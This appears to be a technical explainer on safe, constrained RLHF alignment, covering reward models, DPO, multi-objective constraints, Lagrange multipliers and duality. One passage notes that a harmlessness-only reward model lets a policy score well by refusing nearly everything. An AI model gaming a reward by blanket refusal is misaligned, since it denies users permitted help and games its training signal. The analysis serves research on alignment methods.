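# Safe alignment of language models under several constraints: primal-dual methods and last-iterate convergence

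## How language models are trained on preferences

Constrained alignment trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average score on other qualities, usually harmlessness, above limits set by the developer. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method best known from ChatGPT. Many algorithms for the constrained problem are primal-dual methods, which repeatedly adjust the model and a weight on each limit together. The classical guarantees for these methods mostly describe an average over all training steps, but developers usually release the final model.

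### The model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It generates a response by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and appending it to the text. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

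In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions that earn reward, such a rule is called a policy. In a typical problem, an agent acts many times in a row, and each action changes the situation in which it acts next. The standard setup for language models is much simpler, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as a single action, the model receives one reward for it, and the episode ends.

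Training begins with a model that has only learned to continue text from the web. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model. Given the opening of a sentence about the American president in 2006, it produces the right name and then runs on into unrelated dates and treaty titles. To correct this, developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts to fine-tune InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work. The fine-tuned model then serves as the fixed reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Later training starts from it, and developers measure how far the model has moved from it.

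### Comparisons and the reward model

Writing good responses by hand is slow, and people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better, so the second stage collects such judgements. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

A statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, turns these judgements into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

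$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

People are equally likely to choose either of two responses with equal scores. If the scores differ by 1, people choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88% of the time.

Nobody observes the hidden scores, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The fitting method is maximum likelihood: among all the settings the network can take, find the one under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. With $y_w$ for the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ for the other, this amounts to minimising

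$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the dataset. A pair costs little if the reward model puts the preferred response well ahead, and a lot if it has the order wrong.

This formula uses only differences between scores, so comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt would leave the fit unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such shifts don't change the best policy in ordinary RLHF either. They do matter when the average score must stay above a fixed number, because they can change which policies meet that requirement. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

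The scores are also fairly rough estimates. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the labellers whose data had trained them, and 70% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other at about the same rate, but a response can still easily score well without being good.

### The objective and the KL penalty

In the third stage the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

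$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference.

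The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that movement. A large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. The effect is easy to calculate, because the best policy over all conceivable policies has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and that one scores 1 point higher. With $\beta=10$ the best policy gives the better response 52% of the time, with $\beta=1$ it gives it 73% of the time, and with $\beta=0.25$ the figure is 98%. For a real model the formula is of no direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write.

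Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing a policy that moves away from the reference model. The reward model is accurate only for the kind of text that people compared, so a policy that produces very different text can get high scores that don't reflect what people prefer. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

### Gradients, step sizes and the shape of the objective

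A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which number in the billions for a large language model. The gradient of the objective is a list with one entry per parameter, each giving the rate at which the objective changes as that parameter increases. Gradient ascent moves all the parameters a little in the direction of the gradient, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The step size controls how far the parameters move each time. Small steps make the process slow, while large ones can overshoot the peak and leave the objective lower than before. Gradient descent minimizes a quantity by moving the parameters in the opposite direction to its gradient.

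Whether this procedure reaches the best point depends on the shape of the function. A concave function is shaped like a dome, so a straight line between any two points on its surface never rises above the surface. It has no lower peaks where the procedure could get stuck. A convex function is shaped like a bowl and suits minimisation for the same reason.

The RLHF objective is concave as a function of the policy itself, meaning the full table of probabilities. Tossing a fair coin for each prompt to decide which of two policies responds gives a third policy. Its average reward is exactly halfway between those of the first two, and its divergence from the reference policy is at most halfway between theirs. Its objective value is therefore at least halfway between theirs, as concavity requires.

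Training adjusts the network's parameters, however, not the table itself, and as a function of those parameters the objective is no longer a dome. This happens even in a toy problem from *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026). The problem has two responses and one parameter $\theta$, and the first response has probability $1/(1+e^{\theta})$. If only that response earns a reward, the average reward is a straight line in the probability but an S-shaped curve in $\theta$, flat at both ends and neither convex nor concave. The objective for a network with billions of parameters is much more complicated. Many theorems about constrained training hold for the table of probabilities, and extending them to networks takes extra work or extra assumptions.

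### Three ways to update the policy

Text consists of discrete tokens, so one cannot differentiate the reward through the sampled response. Policy gradient methods instead sample responses and compute the advantage of each, which is its reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). It was designed to allow several gradient steps on the same batch of samples, which often caused destructively large changes with the plain method. PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, for instance from 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that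 a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this band and −0.39 without it. The band limits how far the policy moves from one round of updates to the next, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference policy.

The natural policy gradient serves a similar purpose by changing the direction of the step. A small change in one parameter may transform the output while a large change in another does nothing, so the distance between two models' parameters is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. Kakade introduced the method in 2001, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as measuring progress in distribution space rather than parameter space. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the output probabilities.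 *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that in the simplest case, where every response has its own freely adjustable parameter, the update multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its advantage, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

This makes the natural policy gradient convenient to analyse, but the method is hard to run on a large network because the matrix is usually too big to compute, store and invert, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. Li and colleagues therefore prove their results for the natural policy gradient but run their experiments with PPO-style updates, reasoning that both keep each change to the policy small.

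Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact formula for the best policy and solve it for the reward. The troublesome term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels, which leaves a loss on the policy alone:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

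Each DPO training step makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

### What a single score hides

So far we have assumed that each response gets one score. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's password-protected Wi-Fi network, and the model could respond in three ways. The scores below are invented, and higher is better in both columns.

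| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses without explanation | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives a working break-in procedure | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains how such passwords work and suggests asking for guest access | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Training on the sum treats the break-in procedure and the guest-access answer as equally good. A developer who finds the break-in procedure unacceptable can express that in a single number only by reweighting the columns, and the new weights may not work well on other prompts.

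Researchers found early on that helpfulness can conflict with truthfulness and harmlessness. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports separate comparison datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness, which "often stand in opposition to each other". The annotators for *Safe RLHF* (2023) ranked each pair of responses twice, once for each of these two qualities. For a prompt about how to become a serial killer, they ranked the more complete and better structured response higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness.

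Training one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data measurably reduces its accuracy. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on one kind of data or both. Of the test items that at least one single-purpose model scored correctly, the jointly trained models got only 62% right on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. The base models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so the loss may be larger or smaller in the reward models that large developers use.

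Separate scores can still be unreliable. In the same experiments, the models trained only on harmlessness scored the refusal higher in 99% of cases that called for one, but scored the answer higher in only 6% of cases where answering was right. A policy could therefore score well with such a model by refusing nearly everything. Helpfulness and harmlessness are not simply opposites, either. On a test full of answers that look helpful but miss the instruction, the harmlessness-trained models chose correctly 65% of the time and the helpfulness-trained ones 23%.

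With separate scores, a developer can at least state the aim more exactly, which is to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmlessness score at or above a chosen threshold. The model that people use has to meet this condition. Leading developers now run many rounds of training and sometimes merge several models, but according to Lambert, the model at the end of reinforcement learning is often the one served to users. It therefore matters whether training can find the best model that meets the stated limits, and whether the model at the end of training is that model.

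## Combining several objectives: weights and constraints

Li and colleagues divide the qualities that a developer cares about into two sets. The set $\mathcal{S}$ holds the qualities to maximise, and the set $\mathcal{H}$ holds those that only have to reach a minimum. Every quality $k$ has its own reward model $R_k$. The developer gives each quality in $\mathcal{S}$ a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to one, and each quality in $\mathcal{H}$ a threshold $b_j$. The problem is then

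$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\in\mathcal{S}} w_k R_k(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R_j(x,y)-b_j\big]\ge 0 \;\text{ for every } j\in\mathcal{H}.$$

The shifted score $R_j-b_j$ is the constraint reward, and its average must be at least zero. Many papers instead use a cost, which measures harm and must stay below a limit. Reversing its sign gives a constraint reward. If $\mathcal{H}$ is empty, the problem is ordinary RLHF on a weighted sum. *Safe RLHF* studies the case where $\mathcal{S}$ contains only helpfulness and $\mathcal{H}$ contains only harmlessness. Because the constraint applies to an average over prompts, a policy can satisfy it and still respond badly to some of them.

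### Pareto-optimal policies

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every quality and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto front is the set of score combinations that these policies achieve. In the Wi-Fi example, the refusal scored 0 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, the break-in procedure 5 and 0, and the guest-access answer 2 and 3. None of them dominates another. The guest-access answer would dominate a rambling answer with scores of 1 and 2.

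A policy that maximises a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal if every weight is positive, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. A weight of zero breaks this guarantee, because improvements in that quality then don't raise the sum. The KL penalty leaves some probability on every response that the reference policy can produce, including the rambling one, so the trained policy usually falls a little short of the Pareto front on the rewards alone. It is Pareto-optimal only if closeness to the reference policy counts as one of the objectives.

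Constraints can select a response that no weights would. Suppose the guest-access answer scored only 2 for harmlessness. If the weight on helpfulness is above 4/9, the break-in procedure has the highest weighted sum, and if it is below 4/9, the refusal does. The guest-access answer never has the highest sum, but it is the most helpful single response with a harmlessness of at least 2, so a constraint requiring that level would select it.

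This advantage disappears once the policy may choose at random. Choosing between the refusal and the break-in procedure by coin toss gives an average harmlessness of 2 and an average helpfulness of 2.5, which beats the guest-access answer. However, it also gives out the break-in procedure half the time, which the averages don't show. If every possible policy is allowed, such mixing fills every dent in the front, so each point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights. A neural network can't express every mixture, so dents may remain in practice.

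Weights and constraints differ mainly in what the developer has to specify. If some policy exceeds every threshold, the solution of the constrained problem also maximises a weighted sum, with a suitable weight on each constraint reward. A primal-dual method searches for those weights during training, while a developer who uses a fixed weighted sum has to find them by trial and error.

### When the scores change scale

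Consider a prompt with two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. A complete answer with dangerous details scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a safer, less complete answer scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. Let $\beta=1$. With a weight of one half on each quality, the weighted sums are 0.5 and 1.5, and the best policy gives the safer answer 73% of the time.

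Alternatively, the developer could maximise helpfulness while requiring an average harmlessness of at least 2.1. Without that requirement, the best policy would give the safe answer only 27% of the time. Each safe answer contributes 3 points, so meeting the requirement means giving the safe answer at least 70% of the time. The best policy gives it exactly 70% of the time, because a higher rate would reduce helpfulness and move the policy further from the reference policy.

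Now suppose the developer collects new helpfulness comparisons from more consistent labellers, and 98% of them prefer the complete answer, up from 73%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in helpfulness grows from 1 to 4. The table shows the effect of this change and of two changes to the harmlessness scores.

| Change to the scores | Safe answers with equal weights | Safe answers with a harmlessness threshold of 2.1 |
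|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 70% |
| Helpfulness gap grows from 1 to 4 | 38% | 70% |
| All harmlessness scores double | 92% | 35% |
| All harmlessness scores rise by 1 | 73% | 37% |

With fixed weights, changing only the helpfulness model nearly halves the share of safe answers. To keep that share at 70%, the developer would have to raise the weight on harmlessness from 0.46 to 0.69. The threshold needs no adjustment, because it refers only to harmlessness.

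But a threshold keeps its meaning only if the harmlessness scores keep the same scale and zero point. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score nearly halves the share of safe answers if the threshold stays the same. Comparisons don't fix the zero point, so retraining the harmlessness model can shift the scores even if the labellers' preferences haven't changed. After each retraining, the developer has to check what the old threshold now allows.

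### More than one constraint

Two thresholds may be impossible to meet together even if each can be met alone. Suppose the developer uses the original Wi-Fi scores and optimises a third quality, such as brevity, while setting thresholds of 3 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores add up to at most 5 for every response, so their averages can't add up to more than 5 under any policy. A policy can therefore meet either threshold, but not both. The constrained problem has no solution, and an algorithm that raises the weight on each violated constraint will keep raising weights indefinitely.

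Only a policy that always suggests guest access can meet thresholds of 2 and 3, and it does so with no margin. Li and colleagues also exclude such borderline cases by assuming Slater's condition, which requires some policy to exceed every threshold by a positive margin. Lowering the thresholds to 1.9 and 2.9 would satisfy it, with a margin of 0.1. For neural networks, they also assume that the network can express a policy with such a margin. A developer can't verify this from the thresholds alone, because it depends on the prompts, the reward models and the network.

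At the other extreme, a constraint may have no effect. In the example with two responses, training on helpfulness alone already gives 27% safe answers and an average harmlessness of about 0.8, so thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7 would both lead to the same policy. Such a constraint does not bind, and its correct weight is zero. A satisfied constraint is therefore poor evidence that a constrained method works, unless training without the constraint would have violated it.

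Constraints can also be near-copies of each other, for example if a developer trains one reward model to detect insults and another to detect harassment. If the two scores were identical, only the higher threshold would matter. If the thresholds were also equal, the individual multipliers would not be unique, because any division of the same total weight between them would produce the same policy. In a fixed weighted sum, however, duplicating a score can change the policy. In the two-response example, counting the harmlessness score twice, with a weight of one third on each of the three terms, raises the share of safe answers from 73% to 84%, while repeating the constraint would leave it at 70%.

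### Choosing the thresholds

The mathematics does not determine the thresholds, so someone, usually the developer or researcher, has to decide how harmless the model must be. *Safe RLHF* sets the limit at a cost of zero, while *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests its algorithm on the same kind of problem, leaves the limit to the user.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, derived thresholds from data, though for a different purpose. Beyond what they call the proxy point, a higher score from a reward model tends to go with worse text. They used constraints to raise each reward model's score to its proxy point and no further.

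For their test case, they trained a small model, GPT-2, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, allowing for synonyms. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for human ratings, they averaged other automatic measures of text quality and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, without a KL penalty, this average first rose and then fell.

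The two rewards are correlated, which affects where their thresholds should be. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, and its peak was at a different pair of values from the proxy points found for each reward separately. Setting the thresholds at this joint peak also gave better results in training. Thresholds for related qualities may therefore all be somewhat wrong if they are set one at a time.

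The two most successful versions had the objective of staying close to the original model, with constraints requiring each reward to reach its threshold. One version treated the thresholds as minimums. The other required the rewards to equal them and did slightly better by the end, perhaps because the version with minimums let the intent score exceed its proxy point. Both outperformed PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten runs to tune those weights, as many as they used to find the thresholds. The theory of Li and colleagues does not cover the version with exact thresholds, because requiring a score to equal a number amounts to one constraint from below and one from above, and no policy can satisfy both with room to spare.

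The results were sensitive to the choice of thresholds. Setting them 10% too low made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues also let a search algorithm adjust the thresholds within a single run, which saved a lot of computation. They caution that their range of workable thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good pair by luck. All of these methods need access to the evaluation score, which is expensive if it comes from people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reused the approach with a single learned reward model, repeating the search for the proxy point several times and keeping the most cautious value.

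### Tracing the trade-offs

A developer may not know in advance which compromise is best and may want to see a range of them. The direct approach is to train a separate model for each of several sets of weights. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?*, this takes one training run and one copy of the model per set.

Early work mostly tried to reduce the computation this requires. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended DPO to several objectives with chosen weights. They report that their method, MODPO, matched or outperformed existing methods on safety alignment and long-form question answering, with about a third of the computation of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO still produces a separate model for each set of weights.

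Another idea is to train one network per objective and average their parameters, in proportions that reflect the desired trade-off. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which this fails. Three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and each of three reward models gives one point to a different response. The network multiplies two layers together, so averaging the three single-objective networks in proportions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ gives the responses raw scores of $a_1^2$, $a_2^2$ and $a_3^2$ before conversion to probabilities. With $\beta=1$ and weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 on the rewards, the best policy needs raw scores that are 1/3 and 2/3 above the lowest one. The proportions would have to be at least 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which is impossible because proportions must add up to 1. The example proves that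 averaging can miss the best policy, but not that it misses by much in large models.

Rewards-in-context, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a single model instead of separate ones. As Agnihotri and colleagues describe it, users include the rewards they want in the model's input. Agnihotri and colleagues doubt that users can express what they want this way, and ask what an instruction such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean.

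Their own method, multi-objective preference optimisation (MOPO), maximises one quality and sets minimums for the others, so it traces the front by varying thresholds rather than weights. It works directly on comparisons, without reward models. Each minimum applies to the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a comparison policy. This probability lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change if a hidden score is shifted, which removes the problem of the arbitrary zero. The difficulty of meeting a threshold still depends on the comparison policy, since beating a weak one 60% of the time is easier than beating a strong one. MOPO applies each threshold to a pessimistic estimate of the probability, because estimates from a limited dataset may be too high.

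In a synthetic test where Agnihotri and colleagues knew the true Pareto front, constrained optimisation came close to it, while DPO on a weighted combination of the two rewards missed large parts. Each weighting produces only one trade-off, so this doesn't show that other weights couldn't reach the rest of the front. With real preference data and the small model phi-1.5, they varied the threshold on one quality and obtained fronts about as good as, or better than, those of rewards-in-context and PARM, both of which take the user's preferences as input.

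They prove a condition on the thresholds under which the solution is Pareto-optimal, but applying it requires values from the Pareto front, which the method is supposed to find. They call the condition overly conservative and computationally demanding to check. The practical algorithm instead resets each threshold at regular intervals to a fixed fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. This avoids a search for thresholds, but the constraint then requires only that the final model keep most of its own earlier performance. A developer with a fixed safety standard needs the model to meet that standard regardless of how well earlier versions did.

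### Experiments with more than one constraint

Agnihotri and colleagues also trained Zephyr-7b-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, on helpfulness, humour and harmlessness together, using one as the objective and the other two as constraints. The table gives average normalised rewards on 2,000 test prompts, where higher is better.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
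| RLHF on helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| RLHF on humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| RLHF on harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rewards-in-context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training on one quality badly damages the other two. MOPO dominates MODPO and rewards-in-context, but not PARM, which scores higher on harmlessness. The paper describes MOPO's trade-offs as the most balanced, although PARM's three scores are closer together. PARM would be the better choice here for a developer who cares most about safety.

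In a second experiment, MOPO had to improve helpfulness under two constraints, a minimum and a maximum response length. The average length fell within this range in every case, although individual responses could still be too short or too long.

Most published work uses a single constraint. At least four experiments do, in *Safe RLHF*, the work of Li and colleagues, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*. The last of these uses Pythia-70m, a tiny model by current standards. Three more papers formulate the problem with one average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts DPO to this problem, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*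 (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and steers its output during generation.

The experiments by Moskovitz and colleagues and by Agnihotri and colleagues used at most two constraints. The problem that Li and colleagues analyse allows any number, but none of these papers reports an experiment with three or more, though such experiments may exist elsewhere. There is therefore little evidence on how the algorithms perform when many thresholds conflict or overlap.

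## Lagrange multipliers and the dual problem

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to drop the constraints and add each constraint reward to the objective, with a weight that makes violations expensive. Let $J(\pi)$ stand for the original objective and $h_j(x,y)=R_j(x,y)-b_j$ for the constraint reward of quality $j$. The weight on that constraint is its Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda_j\ge 0$, and the sum is the Lagrangian:

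$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{H}}\lambda_j\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[h_j(x,y)\big].$$

A multiplier sets how much a constrained quantity counts relative to the weighted reward. If $\lambda_j=0.6$ for the harmlessness constraint, one point of average harmlessness counts as much as 0.6 points of weighted reward. The Lagrangian therefore subtracts 0.6 for each point by which a policy's average falls below the threshold and adds 0.6 for each point above it.

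The hard constraints can be replaced by an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the multipliers that minimize the Lagrangian. If the policy violates a constraint, the opponent can drive the Lagrangian to minus infinity by raising that constraint's multiplier without limit. If the policy satisfies every constraint, the opponent can do no better than set all the multipliers to zero, which leaves $J(\pi)$. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the solution of the constrained problem. In the dual problem, the opponent picks the multipliers first, and the policy is the best response to them. This order is easier to handle because the best response has an exact formula.

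### The best policy for fixed multipliers

With the multipliers fixed, all the rewards merge into a single score,

$$S_\lambda(x,y)=\sum_{k\in\mathcal{S}}w_kR_k(x,y)+\sum_{j\in\mathcal{H}}\lambda_jh_j(x,y),$$

and the Lagrangian is an ordinary RLHF objective with $S_\lambda$ as its reward. The exact formula for the best policy therefore carries over, with $S_\lambda$ in place of the single reward:

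$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{S_\lambda(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z_\lambda(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{S_\lambda(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

Li and colleagues prove this by setting derivatives to zero. A shorter proof solves the formula for the score, which gives $S_\lambda=\beta\log(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_\lambda$, and puts the result back into the Lagrangian. For any policy $\pi$,

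$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is zero if $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the only optimal policy.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that an arbitrary choice of multipliers generally gives the wrong policy. Solving the dual problem means finding the correct ones. In the earlier example with a harmlessness threshold of 2.1, the correct multiplier is 0.62, and it rises to 1.62 when the gap in helpfulness grows from 1 to 4.

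### The dual function

The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach for given multipliers. The identity above shows that this is its first term:

$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{S_\lambda(x,y)/\beta}\big]\Big].$$

The dual problem replaces a search over all policies with a search over one number per constraint. The inner average is over responses from the reference policy, so a developer can estimate $D$ from stored responses before any training, which is the basis of one-shot methods. If every multiplier is zero, the formula gives the value of RLHF without constraints, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* notes for a single cost.

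Differentiating with respect to one multiplier gives

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial\lambda_j}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{S_\lambda/\beta}\,h_j\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{S_\lambda/\beta}\big]}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\lambda}\big[h_j(x,y)\big].$$

The fraction is an average over the reference policy with weights $e^{S_\lambda/\beta}/Z_\lambda$, which turn the reference policy into $\pi_\lambda$. The slope of the dual function $D$ in $\lambda_j$ is therefore the average of constraint reward $j$ under $\pi_\lambda$, the best policy for the current multipliers. This slope is negative when $\pi_\lambda$ violates constraint $j$ and positive when it satisfies the constraint with slack, so gradient descent on $D$ raises $\lambda_j$ in the first case and lowers it in the second.

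A second differentiation gives the curvature:

$$\frac{\partial^2D}{\partial\lambda_i\,\partial\lambda_j}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)}\big(h_i(x,y),h_j(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

The covariance compares responses to the same prompt and is then averaged over prompts. Differences between prompts contribute nothing, because the policy chooses only the responses. With a single constraint, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, so $D$ is convex. It is also convex with several constraints. If responses that score well on one constraint tend to score badly on another, the covariance between the two scores is negative, and raising the first constraint's multiplier lowers the average score on the second.

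The curvature determines how large a step an algorithm can safely take. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) show that with one constraint it is at most the squared gap between the highest and lowest constraint reward for a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $4\beta$. They also give a cruder bound from only the size of the fitted reward parameters. In their test on human comparisons of safety and helpfulness, that size was about 116 and $\beta$ was 0.3, so the cruder bound was near 45,000. Since the real curvature can be much smaller, they took larger steps than this bound allows, without a proof of convergence.

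Huang and colleagues derive the same gradient and curvature but make two slips. They justify the bowl shape by describing $D$ as a minimum of straight-line functions of $\lambda$, when it is a maximum. They also bound the curvature by $G/\beta$, where $G$ is the largest size of the safety scores. Suppose a score is 10 or −10 with equal probability. Then $G$ is 10 but the variance is 100, so the bound should be $G^2/\beta$. Their step size of $\beta/G$ would be ten times too large in this case, and should be $\beta/G^2$. Neither slip affects the formula for $D$.

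### Strong duality and Slater's condition

Any set of multipliers $\lambda$ gives an upper bound, $D(\lambda)$, on the best constrained value. A policy $\pi$ that satisfies the constraints has non-negative average constraint rewards, so its Lagrangian is at least $J(\pi)$, and $D(\lambda)$ is at least as large as its Lagrangian. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds. Strong duality means that the lowest bound equals the best constrained value.

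Most of the proof follows from the gradient formula. Suppose $D$ has its minimum over non-negative multipliers at $\lambda^*$. The slope at $\lambda^*$ must be zero for each positive multiplier. For each multiplier at zero, the slope can't be negative, or raising the multiplier would lower $D$ further. Because the slopes are average constraint rewards, the policy $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ satisfies every constraint, and each multiplier times its average constraint reward is zero. The Lagrangian of this policy is therefore $J(\pi_{\lambda^*})$, which equals the upper bound $D(\lambda^*)$, so no policy that satisfies the constraints can do better. The pair $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ and $\lambda^*$ is a saddle point, meaning that no change of policy raises the Lagrangian with the multipliers fixed, and no change of multipliers lowers it with the policy fixed.

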